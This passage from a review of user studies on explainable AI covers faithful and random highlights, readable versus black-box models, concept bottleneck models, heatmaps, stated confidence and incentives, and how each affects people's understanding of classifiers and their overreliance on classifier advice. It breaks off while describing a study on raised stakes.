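The researchers checked the highlights by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers gave their original answers for at least 97% of tweets with the faithful highlights, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and by how often people changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong one.

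| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Changed to the classifier's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected people's stated trust more than explanations did, and no explanation increased that trust. With the most accurate classifier, people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but they followed its wrong predictions six times as often. This comparison rests on few observations, because the classifier made only about one mistake per person and each group had about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues say that their measure of how often people followed wrong predictions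 needs further validation.

They also conclude that a faithful explanation can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. This seems to conflict with the bail study, but participants in the two studies had different evidence. Anyone reading a tweet can see if the classifier has mislabelled it, whereas the law students saw no individual decisions and had to judge the model by its explanation. Lending is closer to the bail study, since a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

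### Whether readable models are easier to understand

Computer scientists usually classify a model as interpretable by its form. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested whether people who might use such models understand them better. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in education and another with 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted which students would fail, and the housing models predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

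Each participant worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP scores showing how much each feature contributed. For each model, the participant predicted the output for one case and named the feature that had the most influence overall.

The researchers found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task in either study. Participants also rated the readable models as more confusing. But the two kinds of readable model gave different results. These are the shares in the education study who correctly named the student's first-year grade as the most important feature:

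| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) |
| Linear formula | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Black box without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) |

Many people who saw a tree chose the feature at the top or one near the bottom as the most important, whether or not it was. Sokol and Vogt describe much the same misreading. In the housing study, 74 of the 76 people who saw the tree split fairly evenly among three features, while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula chose the same one.

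Bell and colleagues' comparison favoured the black boxes in one respect, because all of them came with some explanation. Every participant saw how important each feature was to the model overall, even those whose black box had no SHAP scores. For that group, more important features were shaded darker, so they could answer the second task by finding the darkest row. Each person also did each task only once per model, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people understood both kinds of model equally well.

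The best form for an explanation may depend on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that some favoured rules and others linear weights. They then tested 340 people over 27,600 trials. Participants tried to predict a small neural network's outputs with the help of a surrogate decision tree, a surrogate linear formula or both. They also tried to flip the network's output by changing one feature of a case.

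The linear formula helped most with data on wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with data on edible and poisonous mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed, though two datasets cannot show that the pattern holds for every kind of data. People were also much worse at predicting the network's outputs when they had to remember the tree's rules than when they could read them. Having to remember the formula's weights did not cause a similar drop. A loan applicant who heard the tree's rules once over the phone would therefore have more trouble predicting the network's outputs than a loan officer with the tree on her screen.

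People found it harder to work out how to flip a model's output than to predict it. This matters for recourse, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to flip the decision. A counterfactual explanation lists some changes that would do so.

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked medical students to rate how well several models explained their predictions, from 1 to 7. One group of 100 saw models that predicted heart disease from a table of patient data, and another group of 101 saw models that looked for tumours in brain scans. These are the median ratings:

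| Model | Heart disease | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neural network, no explanation | 2 | 2 |

In a study by Herm and colleagues, students rated linear regression well below a decision tree for explainability, although textbook rankings often put linear regression first. They rated a random forest of 100 trees almost as highly as a single tree. The researchers think this may be because the students did not see all of the forest's trees, so the ratings probably reflect how the display looked more than how much of the model it revealed.

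In another experiment, 98 students rated post-hoc explanations of the neural network for brain scans. The median rating was 6 for highlighting the area that had led to the prediction, 6 for showing similar scans with their predictions, and 3 for an overview of the areas the network generally relied on. The two best explanations scored higher than the readable tree had for the same type of scan, though a different group of students had rated the tree. The network was also right about 89% of the time, compared with 58% for the tree.

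These ratings give a hospital little reason to replace the network with the tree. They also don't show that the highlights help, because nobody tested whether the students could predict the network's answers or recognise when one was wrong.

### Feeling that one understands

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured both what people thought they understood and what they could work out. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A hundred people received no explanation, and the others received one of three kinds:

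- the points system of a readable model that had made the decision;
- Shapley scores for a neural network, which divide responsibility for the output among the features;
- counterfactuals for the same network, which gave the loan amount and the loan length at which the decision would change.

He chose an applicant for whom the two models behaved alike. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each topic.

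| Measure | No explanation | Points system | Shapley scores | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knew what had helped or hurt them (of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt they knew how to change their request | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew how to change it (of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt they could predict another case | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
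| Could predict another case (of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley scores made people feel better able to change their request, but their test results were almost the same as with no explanation. Counterfactuals made people feel better able to predict other cases but made them worse at it. The points system improved both people's confidence and their test results on every topic, although people given Shapley scores were better at saying which facts had helped or hurt them.

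Some of the correct answers were surprising. For example, applicants had to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500 to improve their chances. This may explain why people without an explanation did so badly on that topic. It may also explain why Shapley scores hardly helped, since people who learn that the loan amount counts against them would normally ask for less. With a points system, they can look up how many points a different amount would bring.

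This experiment is the best evidence here for giving applicants a readable model, but John-Mathews presents the results as preliminary, and they concern a single refusal. The tests also suited the points system, because people could find the answers by comparing points. Its advantage would have been smaller if the model had combined forty features.

People can also mistake accuracy for predictability. In the study of offensive tweets, one classifier was right 97% of the time, and another gave the opposite answers and was right 3% of the time. Anyone who noticed this could predict both equally well, but participants rated the more accurate classifier's predictability at about 3 out of 5 and the less accurate one's at about 2.

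*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how correct an explanation has to be before it helps people predict a model. The 200 participants saw line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with the part it had supposedly used highlighted. Because the researchers controlled the AI, they could set the overlap between the highlight and the part it actually used to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The charts were artificial, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

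People predicted less well at 70% than at 100%, and no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that 85% is good enough. Predictions got worse mainly because fewer people worked out the AI's rule; those who did still predicted well. Correct explanations helped, but even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than guessing.

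Some participants predicted the AI's outputs well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Like a surrogate that gives the right outputs for the wrong reason, they might fail on a new kind of chart. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their test results only when the highlights were completely correct. Real post-hoc explanations are rarely completely correct, so a bank should not treat a survey in which loan officers say they understand the explanations as evidence that they do. It could instead ask them to predict the model's decisions on a few dozen past applications.

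### What online participants can and cannot show

Online experiments are good at isolating the effect of a display because they can assign many people at random to different versions of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with thousands of people and one model, which a bank could not easily do with its own staff. Laypeople are also the right participants for some questions, since most rejected applicants, like the French panel, know nothing about machine learning and see an explanation once. A real refusal would, however, give applicants more reason to study the explanation.

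They are poorer substitutes for professionals. An estate agent would probably notice at once that a one-bedroom apartment should not have three bathrooms, and after a few months with the formula might know when to ignore it. But long experience could also lead people to stop checking a model that is usually right. None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to find out, and Bell's participants spent only about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey.

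Even the studies with more specialised participants mostly relied on people in training. The "domain experts" in the bail study were law students, and two-thirds of the original 47 said they were only somewhat familiar with bail decisions. Herm and colleagues chose medical students partly because experienced staff may hold strong views about medical AI, even though those staff are the people who would use it.

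Participants also had little at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were, and Bohlen and colleagues offered a bonus of at most £5. A loan officer who is held responsible for bad loans has more reason to read a formula carefully, so these experiments may underestimate how much a formula would help her.

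## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

People who understand a model fairly well can still accept its mistakes. To test whether an explanation prevents this, researchers have to include some wrong advice in the experiment and count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people accept more of both, it hasn't helped them judge the model, though their accuracy may still rise because the advice is usually right.

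Ratings of trust are no substitute for these counts, because a loan officer who trusts a system more may simply have stopped checking it.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Both studies used advice from concept bottleneck models, which detect named features, called concepts, and predict from those alone. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, or "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds.

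The researchers assigned people to four conditions:

- **No support:** people decided alone.
- **Label only:** people saw the model's answer.
- **Static concepts:** people also saw which of the six concepts the model had detected.
- **Interactive concepts:** people could also click on a concept to switch it on or off, and the model's answer updated to match.

Everyone judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right about eight of them and wrong about two, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%.

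| Share of correct answers | No support | Label only | Static concepts | Interactive concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Emails the model got wrong | – | 55% | 68% | – |
| All birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

(The approximate figures follow from the others and could be off by four or five points.)

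Showing the concepts raised overall accuracy by only two to four percentage points over the label alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the static concepts seem to have helped in different ways in the two studies. With emails, they helped people catch the model's mistakes, while accuracy on the emails the model got right stayed at roughly 87%. With birds, people who saw static concepts accepted more of the model's right answers but caught no more of its wrong ones. On the birds the model got wrong, these people seem to have done worse than people who had no advice, although the differences on those birds were not significant.

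The email result is the better evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but it isn't strong. Each person saw only two misclassified emails, from a pool of six, and the result might have been different with another six. The difference between 68% and 55% was also barely significant (p = 0.047).

### Correcting the model's concepts

People who could change the concepts were more likely to change those the model had detected wrongly. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. With birds, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. With emails, there was no such benefit (82% and 83%).

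About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird study, accuracy with interactive concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Accuracy on the model's mistakes rose from 60% to 65%.

This comparison is no longer a fair experiment, because people who choose to click may already be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of people brought no gain in the email study, so carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But carefulness may help more with birds than with emails, because anyone who looks closely can see whether a chest is striped, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% for emails. An experiment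 that required a random half of the participants to check every concept would show whether checking itself helps.

Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the conditions in either study. However, people who had changed concepts themselves were less inclined than those who saw only the model's label to agree that the system could outperform a novice. In the bird study, they also did better when the model was wrong than people who saw only the label or the static concepts. A bank that judged explanations by how much trust they produced could therefore reject the ones that helped its staff most.

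A concept model can reach the right answer even when it detects the wrong concepts. For example, it might rightly advise a bank to refuse a loan but wrongly list "rising debts" among the reasons. Bogani and colleagues examined such cases in the bird study. With static concepts, each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds that people answered correctly by about 28%. With interactive concepts, the odds did not fall. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant on its own. If the effect is real, a wrong explanation can lead people to reject good advice, and letting them correct the explanation may prevent this.

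### Skin specialists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept models on specialists as well as laypeople. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease judged whether each of ten images showed a malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All twelve participants could see and change the model's concepts, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without them.

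When the specialists left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model on 82% of images. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original answer on only 66%. Furby and colleagues read this as better-calibrated trust, because 66% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But a similar percentage doesn't show that the specialists agreed with the model on the images it got right. Specialists who changed concepts at some point were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did. Specialists may also have changed concepts mainly on images where they already doubted the answer, which would lower agreement even if the concepts had no effect.

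The other study had 104 laypeople, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Some players had an accurate model and others a less accurate one:

| What players saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

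The improvement from concepts was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, a less strict standard than a two-tailed test. Players who also changed concepts did not do significantly better than those who left them unchanged.

In the simulations by Koh and colleagues, replacing wrong concepts with true ones made the model's predictions much more accurate. When people made the changes in these studies, the predictions mostly did not improve, and with the accurate blackjack model they got worse. One reason is that people often changed a concept just to see what would happen. Another may be that the model weighted the concepts differently from how people would have, so a correct change did not always improve the answer. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the studies' sliders, which let people set a yes-or-no concept to an intermediate value that is hard to interpret. The groups were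 also small, with 13 blackjack players in each.

### Professionals who score sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals doing their usual work of marking arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients' brain waves, breathing and movement. Each marked two recordings unaided, then reviewed one with suggestions from a black-box AI and the other with suggestions from an explained version. They marked two more with AI suggestions from the start, again one with each version.

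The study's "white box" was the same deep neural network as its black box, but with post-hoc highlights on the signals that had most influenced each suggestion and a display of the network's confidence at each moment. The study therefore tests explanations of a black box, not an interpretable model.

Experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal, so Kraft and colleagues used two standards. One was the set of labels from routine clinical practice, the same kind that the AI had learned from. The other was a consensus that combined the clinical labels with the eight professionals' own unaided marks. The measure was the F1 score,

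F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of marks that are correct and R is the share of true arousals that someone marked. These are the scores for the two reviewed recordings, with both kinds of AI support combined:

| Standard | Unaided | After AI review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Clinical labels | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

By the consensus standard, the AI did not help. After the review, the professionals found more of the 76 arousals (64 on average, up from 53) but also made more false marks (90, up from 61). They added many suggested arousals and rarely deleted their own marks. By the clinical standard, they improved a great deal, probably because the suggestions brought them closer to the scoring style the AI had learned.

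Kraft and colleagues also report that, during the review, explanations improved performance by about 30% compared with the black box. This figure compares ratios, not scores:

| Support | F1 of professionals with AI | F1 of AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Review, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

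The 30% figure comes from dividing 0.90 by 0.69. On the scores, the explained version was 13% higher during the review and 7% lower when support came from the start. Each row also comes from a different patient's recording, and all eight professionals were given the same recording for that row, so differences between the recordings could account for much of the apparent effect of the explanations.

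The professionals' opinions were much clearer than their results. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in the black box at 7.3, their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4 and their trust in the explained version at 8.8. All eight said the explanations helped them check the suggestions. One said scoring went much faster with explanations, although the phases that included them typically took about twice as long.

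One professional said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 35% of its marks were right by the consensus standard and 62% by the clinical standard. After the reviews, this person had found 75 of the 76 consensus arousals but had also made 236 false marks, up from 156 unaided.

### When people can check the advice

An explanation can help people catch an error only if they can compare the explanation with something they know or can see. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by varying how difficult the decisions were. In the experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from a list of five. They saw a linear model's answer, and about half also saw LIME highlights on the words that had most influenced that answer.

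The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no advice:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest value a can take with five options. If 92% choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.1. If only 47% do, it is about 0.66. The 14 biographies that the model got wrong covered this range.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted the wrong answer less often than people who did not. As difficulty rose, both groups accepted more wrong answers, but acceptance rose faster in the group with highlights. By the study's estimates, the advantage of highlights disappeared at a difficulty of roughly 0.5, where 60% of people chose the same answer unaided. For the hardest biographies, highlights may have increased overreliance.

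Zhang and colleagues think that people who know the answer can see that the highlighted words are poor grounds for the model's answer, while people who are unsure have nothing to compare the highlights with. This is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is moderate. The change with difficulty was significant for how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the correct profession (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also analysed only the biographies the model got wrong, so they can't tell whether highlights on easy cases improved people's judgement or just made them more likely to reject any answer, including right ones.

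The bird study is consistent with this. People found the species hard to tell apart, but the concepts were easy to check, and people benefited from correcting them. A person who has never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow can still see a striped chest. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that on harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made the answer easy to verify. Similarly, a loan officer may be unable to judge whether an applicant will repay, but she can check the file to see whether "two missed payments" is true. She cannot check in the same way whether missed payments deserve the weight the model gives them.

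In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 from an AI system. In one of the two conditions, participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas of the image that most influenced the score.

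| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiology: right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiology: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers did better on both counts, as a good explanation should help them do. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on defective and on faultless products, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they took no longer on each image.

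The radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. In the figures from Senoner and colleagues, the gain came from following the system more, and the radiologists overruled fewer of its wrong predictions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites the same gain but mistakenly says that they overruled more. If the system were right about 80 X-rays in 100, the rates in the table would give about 69 correct decisions without the heatmap and 76 with it, because the radiologists would accept about eight more right predictions and one more wrong one.

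A hospital could reasonably welcome that result, but relying on the heatmap to guard against the system's errors would be a mistake, because the radiologists caught only about half of them.

The system's answers may have been easier to check in the factory task because every worker also saw a reference image of a faultless product. If the heatmap marked a spot that looked the same in the reference, the worker had a good reason to overrule the system. Radiologists had no image of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

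### The average across 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how accurately people classified things, and each compared AI support with explanations to no support, AI support without explanations, or both. Haag left out experiments in which people only predicted a model's output, so the results concern people's decisions rather than their understanding of the model.

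The meta-analysis expresses each effect as a difference between group averages divided by the spread of individual results:

| Comparison | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI and AI without explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the first effect would be about 6 points and the second about 1. So most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice, and the explanation adds little. In the concept studies, too, adding concepts to the label raised overall accuracy by only a few points.

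Even the small extra gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Commonly, studies gave too little information about how researchers had assigned people to groups, excluded eligible participants after assignment, or had no analysis plan written in advance.

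| Comparison | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no support | 0.62 | 0.37 | – |
| Explained AI and AI without explanation | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The extra gain from explanations was more than five times as large in studies with a high risk of bias as in those with a low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average extra gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). The advantage over no support did not depend on the weaker studies and was, if anything, larger in the better ones.

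Haag counts excluding more than 10% of participants as a warning sign. The email study excluded 9%, but the bird study excluded 38%, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed had been working without support. The people who remained in the unsupported group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

In the comparison with unexplained AI, most of the disagreement between studies came from five unusual results out of 68. Removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to make little difference in most experiments, but to help a lot or do harm in a few. The type of explanation did not account for this variation. The effect was 0.11 for explanations based on features, 0.07 for those based on examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were not significant.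 Haag suggests that how well the explanation fits the task matters more, which is consistent with the difference between the factory and radiology experiments.

The meta-analysis measured only overall accuracy, so a small average effect may hide a larger rise in how often people accepted both right and wrong advice. Most of the studies also used post-hoc explanations, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about readable models. Haag proposes comparing the two once enough experiments exist.

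### Stated confidence

A system can help people decide when to follow it by showing how confident it is, even if it gives no reasons. Suppose a bank's model gets 81 of 100 loan applications right. It reports high confidence on 60, of which it gets 57 right, and low confidence on the other 40, of which it gets 24 right. A loan officer who is right 75% of the time on her own follows the model on the first 60 and decides the other 40 herself. She makes 57 + 30 = 87 correct decisions, more than the 75 she would make alone or the 81 the model would.

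This works only if she is better than the model on the low-confidence cases. If she also finds those 40 applications hard and gets only 60% of them right, she makes 57 + 24 = 81 correct decisions and gains nothing. In either case, she accepts the three errors that the model makes with high confidence. An explanation might help her find those errors if the reasons it gave were visibly wrong.

The experiments by Senoner and colleagues come close to testing confidence against explanation, because both groups saw the system's score. A score near 0 or 100 meant the system was nearly certain, and one near 50 meant it was unsure. With the score alone, factory workers overruled 6.5% of right predictions and accepted 13.6% of wrong ones. With the heatmap as well, these figures fell to 1.4% and 3.1%. For this task, stated confidence was not an adequate replacement for showing people where to look.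 Radiologists showed no such improvement in catching errors with the heatmap.

Other results are harder to interpret because the studies didn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of showing the system's confidence. In Haag's meta-analysis, some of the unexplained systems showed a confidence score and others didn't, so the average of 0.09 covers two different comparisons. In the sleep study, only the explained version showed its confidence. The professionals rated the confidence display (8.5 out of 10) about as helpful as the highlights (8.4), and one of them missed having it when using the black box. Some of the extra trust in the explained version may therefore have come from the confidence display. A third condition, with confidence but no highlights, would have separated the two effects.

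### Known weaknesses and the order of work

Designers can also tell people where a system tends to go wrong. In the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a similar message about the unusual layout largely removed the harm of showing people the formula. It worked because it pointed to the particular case where people needed to be careful, which an overall accuracy figure would not have done.

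Such a notice might have helped in the sleep study. The study's designers had set the AI to miss as few arousals as possible, which meant it made many false suggestions. Kraft and colleagues think this may have led people to trust the AI's coverage too much. One participant skipped every part of a recording that the AI had not marked, and finished in five minutes. Another was surprised to find suggested arousals at times when the patient was awake. With a notice that the AI makes many false suggestions, including some during wakefulness, the professionals would have known what to check for without needing an explanation of how the network worked.

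A notice can warn only of weaknesses that somebody has already found. Senoner and colleagues point out that dust or a change in lighting can cause wrong predictions in a factory. A heatmap that highlights a speck of dust may reveal the problem even if nobody foresaw it. Notices and explanations therefore protect against different errors, and a factory could use both.

Another option is to change when people see the advice. In the sleep study, when professionals scored a recording first and then reviewed it with AI, their undercount of arousals relative to the clinical number was about 24 percentage points smaller than when they had suggestions from the start. Explaining the AI made no significant difference to these totals. Again, different recordings may account for part of the result. The review also took about twice as long, and six of the eight professionals preferred to have suggestions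 from the start.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a larger change for difficult decisions, which is that systems should help with the decision itself instead of explaining how the model reached its answer. For example, a system could show a doctor relevant medical literature or a diagram of a patient's heart sounds, which she can judge with the knowledge she already has. This material can still mislead her if the system selects only what supports its own answer, so researchers would have to test it the same way as an explanation, by including cases where the advice is wrong.

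## Experiments that vary the stakes

In most of the experiments described so far, people lost little or nothing by accepting bad advice. A few researchers have raised the stakes, usually by offering more money for right answers or by telling participants that a mistake could be fatal. If people then follow the AI less or think for longer, the stakes have affected how they decide. But to learn whether higher stakes call for more explanation, researchers have to vary both the stakes and the explanation, and see whether the explanation helps more when the stakes are higher.

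### The effort of checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, though people may make it without noticing. Checking the AI's answer takes more effort than accepting it, so people check when a right answer is worth enough to them or when checking is easy enough. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, as when people have to read a long argument about what a passage means instead of the passage itself.

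They tested this with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
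|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes only |
| 2 | 340, half from Study 1 | Route highlighted or written in words | Less overreliance with the highlighted route |
| 3 | 286, mostly from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the route made the AI's mistakes | Less overreliance when mistakes were more obvious |
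| 4 | 114 | Bonus for a right answer, and whether people saw a highlighted route | Less overreliance with the larger bonus, and with the route |
| 5 | 76 | Pay offered for working with an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

The first three studies varied how hard it was to check the AI's suggestions. In the smallest mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so showing them the route made no difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") were so tedious to follow that people who had them overrelied about as much as people with no explanation. Study 3 showed 15 people a route that turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

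Only Study 4 varied the stakes. Everyone worked on the largest mazes and earned $0.01 for each right answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. The larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). The highlighted route, which made answers easier to check, reduced it more, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). These figures appear to be log-odds. If so, a person who accepted half of the wrong suggestions for $0.01 would accept about 28% of them for $0.50, and a person who accepted half without the route would accept about 8% with it.

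The bonus may have less effect when all of someone's work is equally serious, because participants in this experiment knew both rates and could save their effort for the well-paid mazes. Each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the route separately and did not report whether the route helped more when the bonus was larger.

Study 5 measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. They could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. Choosing the explanation generally lowered the next offer, and refusing it raised the offer. The difference between 100 and the final offer measured how much each person valued the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one,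 and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

The comparisons are more reliable than the amounts, because the rule for changing the offer was crude. Someone who accepted the explanation at 50 credits and refused it at 25 would next see an offer of 62.5. People were also paying partly for convenience. A highlighted route saves work, so people may want it even if it never changes their answer. Study 5 did not test whether people would give up more for it when a mistake cost more.

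### When higher stakes replace an explanation

Under the cost-benefit account, explanations don't always prevent more mistakes when the stakes rise. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a person who checks always finds the true exit, so checking raises her chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that checking feels as bad as losing 5 cents without a route and 1 cent with one.

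| Bonus | Gain from checking | Checks without a route? | Checks with a route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 0.2 cents | No | No |
| $0.10 | 2 cents | No | Yes |
| $0.50 | 10 cents | Yes | Yes |

The route prevents mistakes only at the middle bonus. At $0.50 she would check anyway, so the route only saves her effort. The earlier value-of-explanation model gave a different result because it assumed that people without an explanation accept all advice, however much a mistake costs.

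If she could not check the maze without a route, the route would prevent mistakes at every bonus above five cents, and its value would keep growing with the bonus. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for an explanation most when it gives people information they could not get by trying harder, such as how much weight a black box gave to a missed payment.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) provides weak evidence that incentives can replace AI assistance. Without assistance, raters checking factual claims were right 67.3% of the time if they had no bonus for accuracy and 68.9% of the time if they had one. With assistance, which was evidence and, in one version, also the AI's reasoning and judgements, raters with the bonus did slightly worse than those without it. The assistance therefore added less when raters had a bonus. But none of the bonus's effects on accuracy was significant, and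 unlike in the maze study, the bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### More time, but no better judgement

People who put in more effort don't always make better decisions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people rewarded for performance took longer, looked at more information and chose more accurately than people rewarded at random. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that people took longer but accepted more wrong advice.

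Johnson, at Bielefeld University in Germany, invented a disease so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. Participants looked at pictures of toy-like creatures made of eight blocks, and diagnosed the disease if a creature had at least two of its symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same pictures again with advice from an image classifier, which was right about 28 of them. Johnson recruited 60 people, analysed the results of 52, and varied the stakes through both money and the story:

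| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on screen |
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Range over which the bonus shrank | 75% to 60% | 90% to 75% |

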